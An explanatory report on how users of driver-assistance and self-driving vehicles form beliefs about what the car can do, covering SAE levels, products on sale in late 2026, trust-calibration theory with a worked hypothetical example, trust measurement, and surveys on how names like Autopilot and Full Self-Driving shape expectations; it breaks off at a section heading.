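# Calibrated trust in automated vehicles: how users form beliefs about what a car can do, and how marketing distorts them

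## Driver assistance, self-driving and what users need to know

Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance from the car in front for long stretches, and some American cities have driverless taxis. People who use these vehicles must decide how much to rely on them. Researchers call a user's trust calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the current conditions. Users can also trust a system more or less than its performance warrants. Their trust depends much on what they believe the car can do, and they form those beliefs from many sources besides experience on the road, including the company that sold them the car.

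Suppose a driver joins a motorway on a dry afternoon and switches on a system that steers and controls speed. For an hour the car holds its lane and slows behind lorries without any correction from the driver. Then heavy rain starts on a stretch where traffic has worn the lane lines faint. A van has broken down in the lane just beyond a crest. The cameras may not detect the lines, and the radar may not detect the van until the car is over the crest. In *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), David Harkey, president of the US road-safety institute IIHS, said drivers should be ready to brake when a hill or curve hides a vehicle from the system, and should steer when the lane lines are gone.

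The dashboard may not help drivers much in telling what the car is doing. IIHS showed 80 volunteers video from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes E-Class, where a steering-wheel icon turns from green to grey when automated steering stops. Most volunteers without training struggled to tell when the steering was inactive. Many with training could tell, but often couldn't explain why it had stopped, and drivers who don't know the reason can't anticipate the next time it will happen.

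### Who must watch the road

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels. For a user, the levels differ mainly in who must watch the road.

| SAE level | Who must watch the road | What the human still has to do | Example in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | All of the driving | A car with no automation |
| 1 | The human | Everything except steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
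| 2 | The human | Watch, and correct the car at any moment | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | The system, while engaged | Take over when the car asks | Arcfox Alpha S pilot cars in Beijing |
| 4 | The system | Nothing, within set places or conditions | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | The system | Nothing, anywhere | None |

A Level 2 system is driver assistance. It steers and controls speed while the human watches and remains the driver. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task while it is on. Moss, Behailu and Jordan (2026) draw the same boundary in *What Does It Mean?*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport. They write that the driver need not monitor the system, the vehicle or the road while an automated driving system is active. Watching a film at the wheel is therefore misuse at Level 2 but can be ordinary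 use at Level 3.

At Level 3, the human may look away but has to stay available for a take-over, the moment when the human resumes control. At Level 4, the human no longer has to be available, as long as the car stays within the places or conditions it can handle.

### What is on sale in December 2026

Most buyers will encounter Level 2 systems. By July, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China had one, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Probably the best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It has 1.7 million paying users worldwide, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report from Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. Some owners let FSD drive on 95 per cent of their trips, but it is still a Level 2 system and the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's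 *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*.

Mercedes and BMW have pulled back from Level 3. German regulators approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and the company later brought it to California and Nevada, but left it out of the new S-Class it launched in January 2026 (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). Mercedes told the trade publication WardsAuto that it had reassessed US regulation and the value to customers, and that it was working on a faster Level 3 system. By November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was talking of skipping Level 3 and going straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030 (快科技, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026). BMW does not offer Level 3 on its facelifted 7 Series either, and cites weak demand (Padeanu, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*,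 2026).

China is slowly moving the other way. Its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One of them, the Arcfox Alpha S, has run since January as a pilot fleet on set routes, including the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport. The electric-car maker BYD has a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, but one of its senior executives expects commercial deployment in 2028 at the earliest, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Level 3 cars are hard to find for sale this month.

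Driverless taxis are easier to find. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates commercially across eight US states, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). Tesla's Robotaxi service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida. In October, most of its zones covered only a small part of each city, and the cars kept to low-speed routes and mostly avoided highways, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026).

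The owner of an ordinary Tesla cannot buy a version of the system that needs no supervision. On an earnings call in October, the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. Even then, owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only inside the fleet's zones. Six weeks later, Elon Musk told shareholders he was 99 per cent confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan notes that this was Musk's personal forecast, separate from company guidance. An owner who heard only Musk's forecast would expect much more of next year's car than one who heard only Elluswamy's.

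The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, comes close to being an exception. In November Tesla began inviting some customers to order one for personal use, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software. Musk said in December that Tesla would sell "a few" that month, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The car runs only in geofenced areas, whose boundaries are set in software, and its owner has no controls for driving it anywhere else.

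### The terms, applied to the motorway

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, for which engineers designed it. Drive Pilot's was narrow. In America it worked at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) and needed congested motorway traffic, fair weather, daylight and a high-definition map of the road. A car can therefore leave its domain while still on the motorway, for example when it starts to rain. The domain can also change after purchase. In 2025 Mercedes had dealers install software that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025). Owners who had learned the old limits were then slightly wrong about what the system could do.

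Staying inside the domain does not guarantee that the system will detect every hazard. It can miss the broken-down van even on the kind of road the engineers designed it for.

A mental model is the user's set of beliefs about what the system does, when it works and when it fails. After the hour on the dry motorway, the driver may believe that the car keeps its lane on motorways. It would be more accurate to say that the car keeps its lane when its cameras can see the lines, but the driver has met very few different situations, and nothing in that hour would have revealed the difference. For this reason, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers should measure experience by the different situations a driver has met, as well as by hours or kilometres.

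Walker and colleagues start from Lee and See's definition of trust, which most researchers use: an attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A user who trusts a car expects its system to cope where failure would do harm, for example by keeping the car in its lane during a downpour.

Reliance is what the driver does, such as leaving the system on, glancing at a phone or waiting an extra second before braking. Researchers can observe reliance but must infer trust. The two usually go together, but not always. A tired driver may rely on a system she half doubts, and a driver who trusts the car completely may keep her hands on the wheel because the law requires it.

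Overtrust is trusting a system more than its performance warrants, as the driver does when the rain starts, and undertrust is trusting it less. If the same driver has a fright at the crest and never uses the system again, even on clear, dry roads where it performs well, she undertrusts it on those roads. A driver can also start to overtrust a system without changing her mind about it. Her trust may have been about right during the dry hour but too high ten minutes later, because the system performs worse in the rain and her expectations haven't changed.

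### Knowing what the car can do, and knowing what you must do

Users need two kinds of knowledge, which are easily confused. Capability knowledge is knowing what the system can and cannot handle, such as rain, faint lane lines or a van beyond a crest. Responsibility knowledge is knowing what the user must do while the system is on and who is answerable for the driving. One driver may know that she would be to blame for hitting the van but still believe the car will stop for it. Another may know that the car loses faint lines but think the manufacturer is answerable for the consequences. A warning that corrects one mistake may not correct the other, because the first driver needs to learn about sensors and the second about the law. When Moss and colleagues asked the British public separately about attention and legal responsibility, the shares of correct answers differed.

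Drivers cannot reliably infer how much they must do from how much their car can do. MB.Drive Assist Pro, the Level 2 system now in the Mercedes S-Class, helps throughout a trip, including at turns, junctions and traffic lights, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. Mercedes's Drive Pilot could do little more than drive slowly through a motorway jam, but while it was on, the driver could watch a video and Mercedes accepted responsibility for a crash.

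Mercedes's newer system is Level 2 mostly because of what happens when something breaks. WardsAuto reports that it lacks the full fail-operational design of higher levels, in which equipment keeps working despite a fault. To reach Level 3, Mercedes would mainly have to add backup steering, braking and power. A Level 2 car can drive very well for a very long time and still need a human as the backup. Users can learn from the SAE level whether they are that backup, but little about how well the car drives.

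### Where the beliefs come from

Buyers' beliefs about what a car can do come from sources they encounter in roughly this order: the system's name, advertising, the salesperson, the manual, test ratings, company statistics and their own driving.

Users see a system's name before any explanation of it, and the name is an unreliable guide to what the system can do. According to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla sells FSD as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States and as Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, where German authorities had called the old name misleading. Mercedes used the name Drive Pilot for the Level 2 system in that 2017 E-Class, which requires the driver to watch the road, and later for its Level 3 system, which doesn't while it is engaged.

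Advertising adds pictures of the system in use, usually in good conditions. The salesperson can answer questions, though not always correctly, and may be the only person who ever explains the system to the buyer. The manual states the system's limits and the driver's duties, but only some buyers read it. Tesla's manual plainly described Autopilot, the company's older Level 2 system, as a hands-on feature, but Harkey said in 2019 that the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody". China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, covers user notices, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

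Test ratings come from outside the company, and testers put different cars through the same trials. Company statistics, such as miles driven per crash, cover far more driving than any tester could do, but the company chooses what to count. Only the user's own driving shows how their car performs on the roads they use, but it is limited to what has happened so far.

Walker and colleagues describe this process as a loop. Media reports, other people and the driver's own disposition produce a first mental model, and with it a level of trust, before the driver has used the car. That trust affects how much the driver relies on the system on the first trip. The driver then corrects the model based on what the car does, and brings the corrected model to the next trip. A false belief from an advertisement can persist through many trips if the driver never encounters a situation that would expose it.

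### What a passenger needs to know

The driver of an assisted car uses what she knows about its limits throughout the drive. If she knows that the steering assistance fails when lane lines are faint, she can take over when she sees faint lines. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot use this knowledge in the same way, and a Cybercab has no steering wheel. Her main decision is whether to get in, and for that she needs to know how safely the service as a whole drives. Crash records are therefore far more useful to her than a list of sensor weaknesses. If she trusts the taxi too much, she cannot make up for it by watching the road, while too little trust means she misses a ride and perhaps takes a more dangerous one.

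She also needs to know different things about her responsibilities. She does not have to supervise, but she should know where the car will and won't go, how to reach help, and what happens if it gets stuck. Tesla staff move stuck cars remotely, but the company has not finished the software that would let private Cybercab owners do this themselves. Those owners will therefore lack control, as passengers do, and still have some of an operator's worries.

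Users also need to know which kind of vehicle they are in, and they can't tell from the brand. In October, Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver in every car, while its cars in Texas were carrying passengers with no one supervising. A Tesla owner in Austin can read while riding in a Robotaxi, but she has to watch the road in her own Tesla, even though it may steer itself much as the taxi did.

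## What it means for trust to match performance

The theory of calibrated trust comes largely from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, who supervised automation long before drivers did. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described how people misuse and disuse automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator monitors it badly or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because designers tune an alarm without considering how rare the danger is. If a car is on a collision course once in 10,000 km, and its warning goes off wrongly once in 1,000 km, the driver hears ten false warnings for every true one and may well switch the warning off.

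Parasuraman and Riley used a third word, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a task without enough regard for the person who has to do the rest. Level 2 driving looks like an example, since engineers have automated the steering and speed and left the driver to watch the road. Abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so designers may share the fault when a driver is inattentive.

Seven years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* explained both errors partly by trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators did the opposite and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argue that trust guides people most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and something happens that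 no procedure covers. Few drivers could explain how a camera finds a lane, so they have to rely on trust.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See use two more concepts to describe how well trust fits a machine: resolution and specificity.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a driver rates her trust at 8 out of 10 for a system that fails at one in ten roundabouts, and 8.5 for one that almost never fails. Her trust has poor resolution because a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.

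Specificity has two forms. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions or modes. A driver might trust her car to keep its distance from a lorry but not to change lanes. Temporal specificity means that trust changes from moment to moment as the car's capability does, including when the surroundings cause the change. The motorway driver who trusts her car as much in the downpour as she did in the dry has low temporal specificity, though her trust may still be right on average over the year.

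### Right on average and wrong in the rain

Let s be a condition, such as heavy rain, and let r(s) be the system's true chance of coping with a demanding event in that condition, such as a car cutting in or a stretch of worn lane lines. Walker (2020) likewise defines a vehicle's reliability as a probability. Let t(s) be the user's estimate of r(s). Her trust is calibrated when t(s) is close to r(s) in each condition she meets, not only on average.

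How close it needs to be depends on what she has to decide. Write L for the loss from a failure and B for the burden of driving through the event herself, including the effort and her own risk of a mistake. She should drive manually when

(1 − r(s)) × L > B

or, put differently, when the failure rate 1 − r(s) is higher than B/L. She doesn't know r(s), so in practice she decides using t(s).

In a hypothetical example, the system's success rate in demanding events is 0.999 in dry weather and 0.95 in heavy rain, and 10 per cent of demanding events happen in rain. The ratio of burden to loss is 0.01. The user believes the success rate is 0.994 in all conditions.

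| Condition | Demanding events | System failures | True failure rate | Best choice | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 900 | 0.9 | 0.001 | Leave the system on | Leaves it on |
| Heavy rain | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | Drive manually | Leaves it on |
| Both together | 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.0059 | | |

Her belief is correct on average, since 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.95 is about 0.994. In rain, though, she expects 6 failures per thousand demanding events when the true figure is 50. Because her believed failure rate of 0.006 is below the cut-off of 0.01, she wrongly leaves the system on. In dry conditions, she expects six times as many failures as occur, but that mistake doesn't change what she does.

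The rule determines whether the driver or the system should steer. It never permits a Level 2 driver to look away, whether the system is on or off, because someone must catch the failures even if they happen only one time in a thousand. Watching also reduces L, the loss from each failure, because an alert driver can correct some failures before they do harm. If she stops watching, L rises even though the system drives exactly as well as before.

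The notation makes situations look easier to define than they are. Walker and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on what counts as a single situation from the driver's point of view. An engineer might define heavy rain by how much of the lane marking the camera can detect, while a driver might judge it by the speed of her wipers. She can then be right about what the car can do in heavy rain and still apply that belief at the wrong moment.

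### Trust before the first drive

A buyer has values for t(s) before she has driven the car. Walker and colleagues discuss a 2015 model by Hoff and Bashir that divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as the weather and the driver's confidence in her own driving. Learned trust comes from what the driver knows about the system, and part of it forms before she first uses it. Walker and colleagues find that researchers often confuse the situational and learned layers. They propose a simpler division between expectations, which a person brings to the car, and calibration, which happens as she uses it.

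Users' expectations are likely to vary too little between situations. Someone who has only heard that a car "drives itself" has little reason to expect different performance on dry and wet roads, and may well start with the same t(s) everywhere.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, distinguish three kinds of driver knowledge. The first is the "internal mental model", a phrase they use narrowly for what a driver has absorbed without trying, for example from the media or other people. They include marketing among its sources, and warn that inaccurate marketing can backfire because customers expect the car to do what the advertisement showed. Static knowledge is what somebody deliberately teaches her before she drives, as a manual would. Real-time knowledge is what the car shows her on the road about its current state and what it is about to do.

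The same researchers separate trust *in* a system from trust *with* it. A driver has trust in the system if she believes it will do its job. She has trust with it if she knows its limits and can adapt her use to them, so that the two together drive safely even though the system alone would not. They propose "informed safety", which means telling drivers the system's safety limits so that they can adjust their trust to the right level.

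### Why claims should vary with performance

To decide well, a user needs her trust, t(s), to fall on the same side of the cut-off as the system's performance, r(s), in each condition. She can't observe r(s) directly, and because failures are rare, her own trips reveal it slowly. So for a long time she depends on what others tell her. A claim can help her only to the extent that it varies with r(s), meaning that she would have heard something different if the system had performed differently.

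Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, a slogan should change a buyer's trust only if the company's likelihood of using it depends on how well the car performs. Suppose a buyer is unsure whether a system's success rate in rain is 0.999 or 0.95. When she hears a slogan, she should multiply her odds in favor of 0.999 by the probability of the slogan if the rate is 0.999, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.95. If the company would have used the slogan either way, the two probabilities are equal and her odds should not change. There is reason to suspect that many slogans are like this, because a company earns money from a buyer's trust whether or not that trust is warranted.

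*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) counts trust as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, which rules out trust that matches performance by luck. Suppose an advertisement leads a buyer to expect a reliability of 0.999, and she is right on dry roads. If the company had shipped a worse car with the same advertisement, she would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

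Lee and See collected evidence that people respond to features with no obvious link to capability. Readers trusted a research article more when it included a formal photograph of the author. In studies of systems that help people detect targets, more realistic images increased trust and reliance, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Car commercials also rely mostly on vivid, realistic pictures, though none of this research was about car advertising.

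A company's claim can be true and still mislead drivers. The invented system does cope with 99.4 per cent of demanding events, but believing this led the user to trust it too much in the rain. Even an advertisement could have helped her see that she needed to take over, if it had said that the system fails at one demanding event in twenty in heavy rain. But if every manual warns that the system may not work in rain, snow, glare, tunnels or bends, regardless of how the car performs in them, drivers can't tell from the warning which of these to worry about.

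A claim may also distinguish between cars but not between driving conditions. For example, a single safety score may help a buyer tell good cars from bad ones without helping a driver decide how much to rely on the car in the rain. For drivers, the most useful advice in Lee and See is to show how past performance depends on the situation. They also tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", a goal that sales departments have little reason to share.

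### Whether frank warnings cost lives

Frank warnings might put people off systems that would have made them safer. Khastgir and colleagues note that driver assistance can help only if people use it, and cite research from 2014 which found that drivers used features such as adaptive cruise control for 51 per cent of motorway driving time.

This worry is reasonable under the invented numbers, because scaring a driver off the system altogether leads to a greater loss than letting her overtrust it in rain. Suppose a failure counts as a loss of 100 units and driving manually through a demanding event counts as a loss of 1. Over 1,000 demanding events, a driver who never uses the system loses 1,000 units. A driver who leaves it on everywhere has 5.9 failures and loses 590. A driver who uses it in the dry and takes over in the rain loses 190, with 90 from failures in the dry and 100 from driving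 manually in the wet.

But frank information can also frighten some drivers off using the system, which gives them a total of 190. Suppose everybody who hears a vague, flattering claim leaves the system on everywhere, while a frank claim frightens some people off and persuades the rest to take over in rain. The frank claim gives a better overall result unless it frightens off at least about 49 per cent of the people who hear it. That threshold depends on the made-up figures and on people obeying the warning. If they hear it and carry on as before, the frank claim has no benefit and may put some users off. The calculation also gives the burden of driving and the harm from a failure equal weight, although the driver bears that burden and a failure may injure somebody else.

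Telling drivers about an automated system's limits can raise or preserve their trust in it. Khastgir and colleagues had 56 people experience a low-capability and a high-capability system in a driving simulator. Trust rose when drivers were told what the system could and couldn't do. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) found that explaining limits beforehand prevented the temporary fall in trust that otherwise followed a malfunction.

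Drivers can plan around failures they expect. In the studies Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance.

This is decent evidence that warnings needn't destroy the trust of people already using a system, but much weaker evidence about buyers. The simulator drivers had agreed to take part and were sitting in the car, whereas a customer who reads about failures in rain can buy a different car or decline the option. Teaching people about limits may also work less well outside the laboratory.

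The adoption objection matters more for some vehicles than for others. Walker and colleagues expect overtrust to be the serious safety problem at lower levels of automation, and undertrust to be the main, though less serious, problem at higher levels. A Level 2 driver who believes an exaggerated claim may stop watching the road, in which case the claim has increased danger as well as use. A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't have to watch the road, but she doesn't need exaggerated claims either, because if the taxi is safer than her own driving, she can learn that from crash records.

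### What software updates do to the argument

Companies can change r(s) after a customer has bought the car. Suppose an update raises the invented system's success rate in rain from 0.95 to 0.995. The failure rate is now 0.005, which is below the cut-off, so a driver who still takes over whenever it rains is doing needless work. If a later update lowers the success rate in dry weather from 0.999 to 0.98, she should start taking over in dry weather, but she will have learned from months of good experience that she doesn't need to.

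Of Lee and See's concepts, temporal specificity comes closest to covering software updates, because it requires trust to follow changes in capability. But they were thinking of faults and changes of context, which an operator can often notice, whereas a driver may not notice that an overnight update has changed how the car interprets lane lines.

Software updates can make measured performance a poor guide too, because the measurements describe the car before the update. Testers need a great deal of driving to measure rare failures, and the company may replace the software before they finish. An advertising slogan is no better a guide, since it stays the same when the software changes, so the user may have no good evidence for a while.

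Companies could reduce the problem by attaching each performance claim to a software version and telling owners which conditions an update has affected. Real-time knowledge also helps, because a display that shows the car losing the lane lines reflects the current software. However, the display can't show a hazard that the car has failed to detect. Khastgir and colleagues point out that drivers who start with inaccurate knowledge have to spend mental effort correcting it as they find out what the car really does. An update can require the same effort by making accurate knowledge inaccurate.

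### How researchers measure trust

Researchers ask people about their trust or infer it from what they do, and each method can pick up something else as well.

| Method | What researchers record | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agreement with statements, or a rating from 0 to 100 | People may report comfort or liking |
| Knowledge test | Answers about the system's limits and the driver's duties | A driver may know a limit and ignore it |
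| Gaze | How often and how long the driver looks at the road | She may look without paying attention |
| Hand position | Whether her hands are on or near the wheel | An alarm or the law may keep them there |
| Take-over time | Seconds from a warning or hazard until she steers or brakes | Tiredness, traffic and skill also affect it |

Walker and colleagues find that many trust measures fall short on objectivity, reliability or validity. A measure is objective if different researchers would score the same driver alike, reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures trust and not something close to it. They advise against relying on a single question when a tested scale is available. They also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, before and during use, and combining methods such as questionnaires and eye tracking. These methods sometimes agree. In a study they cite, Hergeth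 and colleagues found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they monitored the automation.

People who are inclined to trust automation may still monitor it well. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues used a questionnaire to score people on their tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and low scorers only 18.7 per cent.

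Drivers' use of automation can also be a misleading measure of their trust. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive a simulated Level 3 car past construction sites and switch the automation on or off as they liked. In their model, a driver uses the automation if her trust is above a personal threshold, the risk seems low enough, or her mental workload is high enough. Trust, perceived risk or both accounted for most participants' choices, and workload mattered for only one. A driver with little trust may therefore leave the system on because the road seems safe, and a researcher who looked only at her use of it would overestimate her trust. In a follow-up with 20 drivers, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, estimated trust from drivers' own reports and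 their use of the system, and suggested that a car could give an earlier take-over warning to a driver whose trust exceeds the car's reliability.

### Why a trust score needs a performance measure

Even a perfect measure of trust would give only t(s). If a driver rates her trust at 70 out of 100, nobody can tell whether that is too much without knowing how the car performs where she drives it. A researcher also cannot read the 70 as a belief that the car succeeds 70 per cent of the time, which would be a dangerously low rate for a car.

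In an on-road study that Walker and colleagues describe, Beggiato and colleagues had 15 people read the manual's section on adaptive cruise control and then drive a set route ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The rise partly reflected drivers learning what the car can do. But limits that drivers hadn't encountered on the road dropped out of their mental models, so the rise is also compatible with growing overtrust in situations where those limits apply.

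The simulator experiment by Khastgir and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. Once drivers knew the systems' limits, they trusted the low-capability system about as much, on average, as the high-capability one. They may have stopped distinguishing between the two, or they may have learned when to step in with the weaker system and trusted themselves and the system to work together, which is what informed safety is supposed to achieve. The averages fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require comparing what drivers did with how each system performed in each condition.

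Asking users whether their trust is well judged doesn't solve this problem. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 users of AI systems in South Korea and found that those who trusted their system more were more likely to think their trust matched its performance. Rehman warns that this perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration. A driver who trusts her car too much would presumably still say that she trusts it about the right amount.

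The usual way to test whether trust matches performance, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, is to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether people's reliance changes with it. Another is to compare people's ratings with the system's known performance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, did this with 418 people in Britain, each of whom judged 15 predictions by an AI system that classifies skin lesions. The researchers varied what they told people beforehand. Only telling them about the system's limitations reliably affected calibration, and it did so in ratings of individual predictions but not of the system as a whole. Classifying skin lesions is very different from driving, but the result suggests asking drivers about rain and dry roads separately instead of asking how much they trust the car.

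Researchers also have to decide how large a mismatch matters. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for AI tools in general, subtracts estimated trustworthiness from estimated human trust and counts a gap above a chosen threshold as overtrust. The threshold should be lower where the risks are higher, and for cars even 0.05 may be too high. In the invented example, the user's gap in rain is 0.994 − 0.95, or 0.044, so she would count as well calibrated at that threshold, although she expects only about an eighth of the failures she will get. Her decision depends on whether the failure rate is above or below 0.01, and she believes it is 0.006 when it is 0.05.

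## What product names lead people to expect

People who know only a system's name are likely to place it in a familiar category and assume it can do what other things in that category do. "Autopilot" brings aircraft to mind, and many people picture a crew sitting back while the plane flies itself. Fewer know how much monitoring the crew still has to do. Somebody who applies this picture to a car will expect to pay less attention than Tesla's Autopilot requires. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has said that the name may lead drivers to believe the automation "has greater capabilities than it does" (cited in *Automated vehicles*, a 2025 consultation by the British government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles). Professionals can make the same mistake. Fortune (2020) noted that some car publications were calling Full Self-Driving "fully autonomous" while Tesla said it wasn't.

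People underestimate some features as well as overestimating others. When Moss and colleagues, of the polling company Ipsos, asked the British public what Autopark does, 42 per cent said that it parks the car without any input from the driver. Only 15 per cent chose the answer the researchers counted as correct, that it helps the driver to parallel park. Automated Valet Parking does park the car without the driver, but only 34 per cent thought so. The Automated Lane Keeping System can drive a car by itself on motorways for extended periods, but 57 per cent thought that it only steered gently or warned the driver about drifting out of the lane, perhaps because of its name.

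A product name doesn't change with driving conditions such as rain, so a driver can learn from it at most roughly what kind of system she has, especially whether she has to watch the road.

### Early surveys of system names

*What's in a Name* (Abraham et al., 2017) reports an online survey about the names of driver assistance and automation features. People expected less automation from systems with "Cruise" in the name. "Assist" seemed to confuse them about whether the system was assisting the driver or the other way around. This confusion is serious in a Level 2 car, because a driver who thinks she is the assistant may wait for an alert from the car before intervening.

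For *What's in a name?* (2020), Teoh analysed a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Each driver answered questions about two randomly chosen names of Level 2 systems, from a list of five: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. The interviewers did not describe the systems or say who made them. According to IIHS, which published the research, 48 per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others. Autopilot had the highest share of drivers who thought each behaviour in the survey would be safe, and the other four names differed much less from one another.

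The names each driver heard were chosen at random, so the gap can't be due to more careless people answering about Autopilot. The names also matched the systems poorly. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers when it failed to detect their hands on the wheel, because it tracked their gaze with a camera instead. If people had judged the systems correctly from their names, they would have been most willing to take their hands off the wheel with Super Cruise, but they were most willing with Autopilot, whose manual told them to keep their hands on.

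British surveys, several of them collected by CCAV, have also asked people whether they can already buy a car that drives itself. In 2018, 53 per cent of British car owners said yes. When the research centre Thatcham repeated the survey in 2022, 52 per cent did, including 77 per cent of those aged 17 to 25. In 2025, Moss and colleagues found that only 25 per cent said yes and 22 per cent were unsure. Thatcham asked car owners about a car that drives "completely autonomously", while Moss and colleagues asked the general public about cars that need no attention for at least part of a journey, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the public became much better informed in three years.

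### What the British public made of five names

The 2025 survey is the most detailed of these studies. Moss and colleagues questioned 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 across the UK between 28 and 31 March, using an opt-in online panel, and weighted the answers to match the population. They asked how much attention is needed when each of several systems is on. People could answer none, some because the person must be "ready to take over in some situations", or full attention because the system only helps.

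The table shows the answers for five Level 2 names, in per cent. Besides Tesla's names, it includes General Motors's SuperCruise and Ford's BlueCruise. The researchers scored full attention as the correct answer. Some totals are off by one point because of rounding.

| Name | No attention | Some attention | Wrong in total | Right | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12 | 32 | 44 | 33 | 23 |
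| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4 | 39 | 44 | 36 | 21 |
| Autopilot | 7 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 23 |
| SuperCruise | 5 | 25 | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| BlueCruise | 4 | 23 | 26 | 27 | 47 |

The share of right answers is similar for the first four names, at 33 to 36 per cent. The names differ more in how many people gave a wrong answer instead of saying they didn't know. Among people who gave an answer, 57 per cent were wrong about Full Self-Driving, 49 per cent about BlueCruise and 47 per cent about SuperCruise, so the gap is a good deal smaller than it first appears in the table.

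Whether people are wrong or unsure matters because it can affect whether they look for more information. A new owner who has no idea what BlueCruise does has a reason to ask the salesperson or open the manual, while one who thinks she already knows what "Full Self-Driving" does from its name has less reason to check.

The right answers may not reflect much knowledge either. Whichever system they were considering, about a third of people said that the driver must pay full attention, even when this was wrong. Moss and colleagues classed Drive Pilot as self-driving, but 32 per cent thought it needed full attention, almost the same as for Full Self-Driving. For the Automated Lane Keeping System it was 42 per cent, more than for any of the Level 2 names, and for "a driverless car" it was 29 per cent. Many of these people probably believe that anyone in a driver's seat should always watch the road.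 That belief is safe in a Level 2 car, but people who hold it haven't learned from the name which kind of car they are in.

People did better on the question about legal responsibility. For Full Self-Driving, 45 per cent correctly said that the person in the driver's seat is fully responsible, and between 38 and 47 per cent said so for the other four names. Comparing the two questions shows that at least 12 per cent held the driver fully responsible for a car in Full Self-Driving but did not say that the driver must pay full attention.

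Names mattered much less when Moss and colleagues asked who was to blame for a particular crash. A driver on a motorway looks down to answer a text message, a coach in front brakes, and the car bumps into it. When the car had Autopilot on, 66 per cent blamed the driver and 15 per cent blamed somebody else. With BlueCruise, the figures were 64 and 13 per cent. But the driver is so obviously at fault that people could answer correctly without knowing anything about either system.

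### What "(Supervised)" changed

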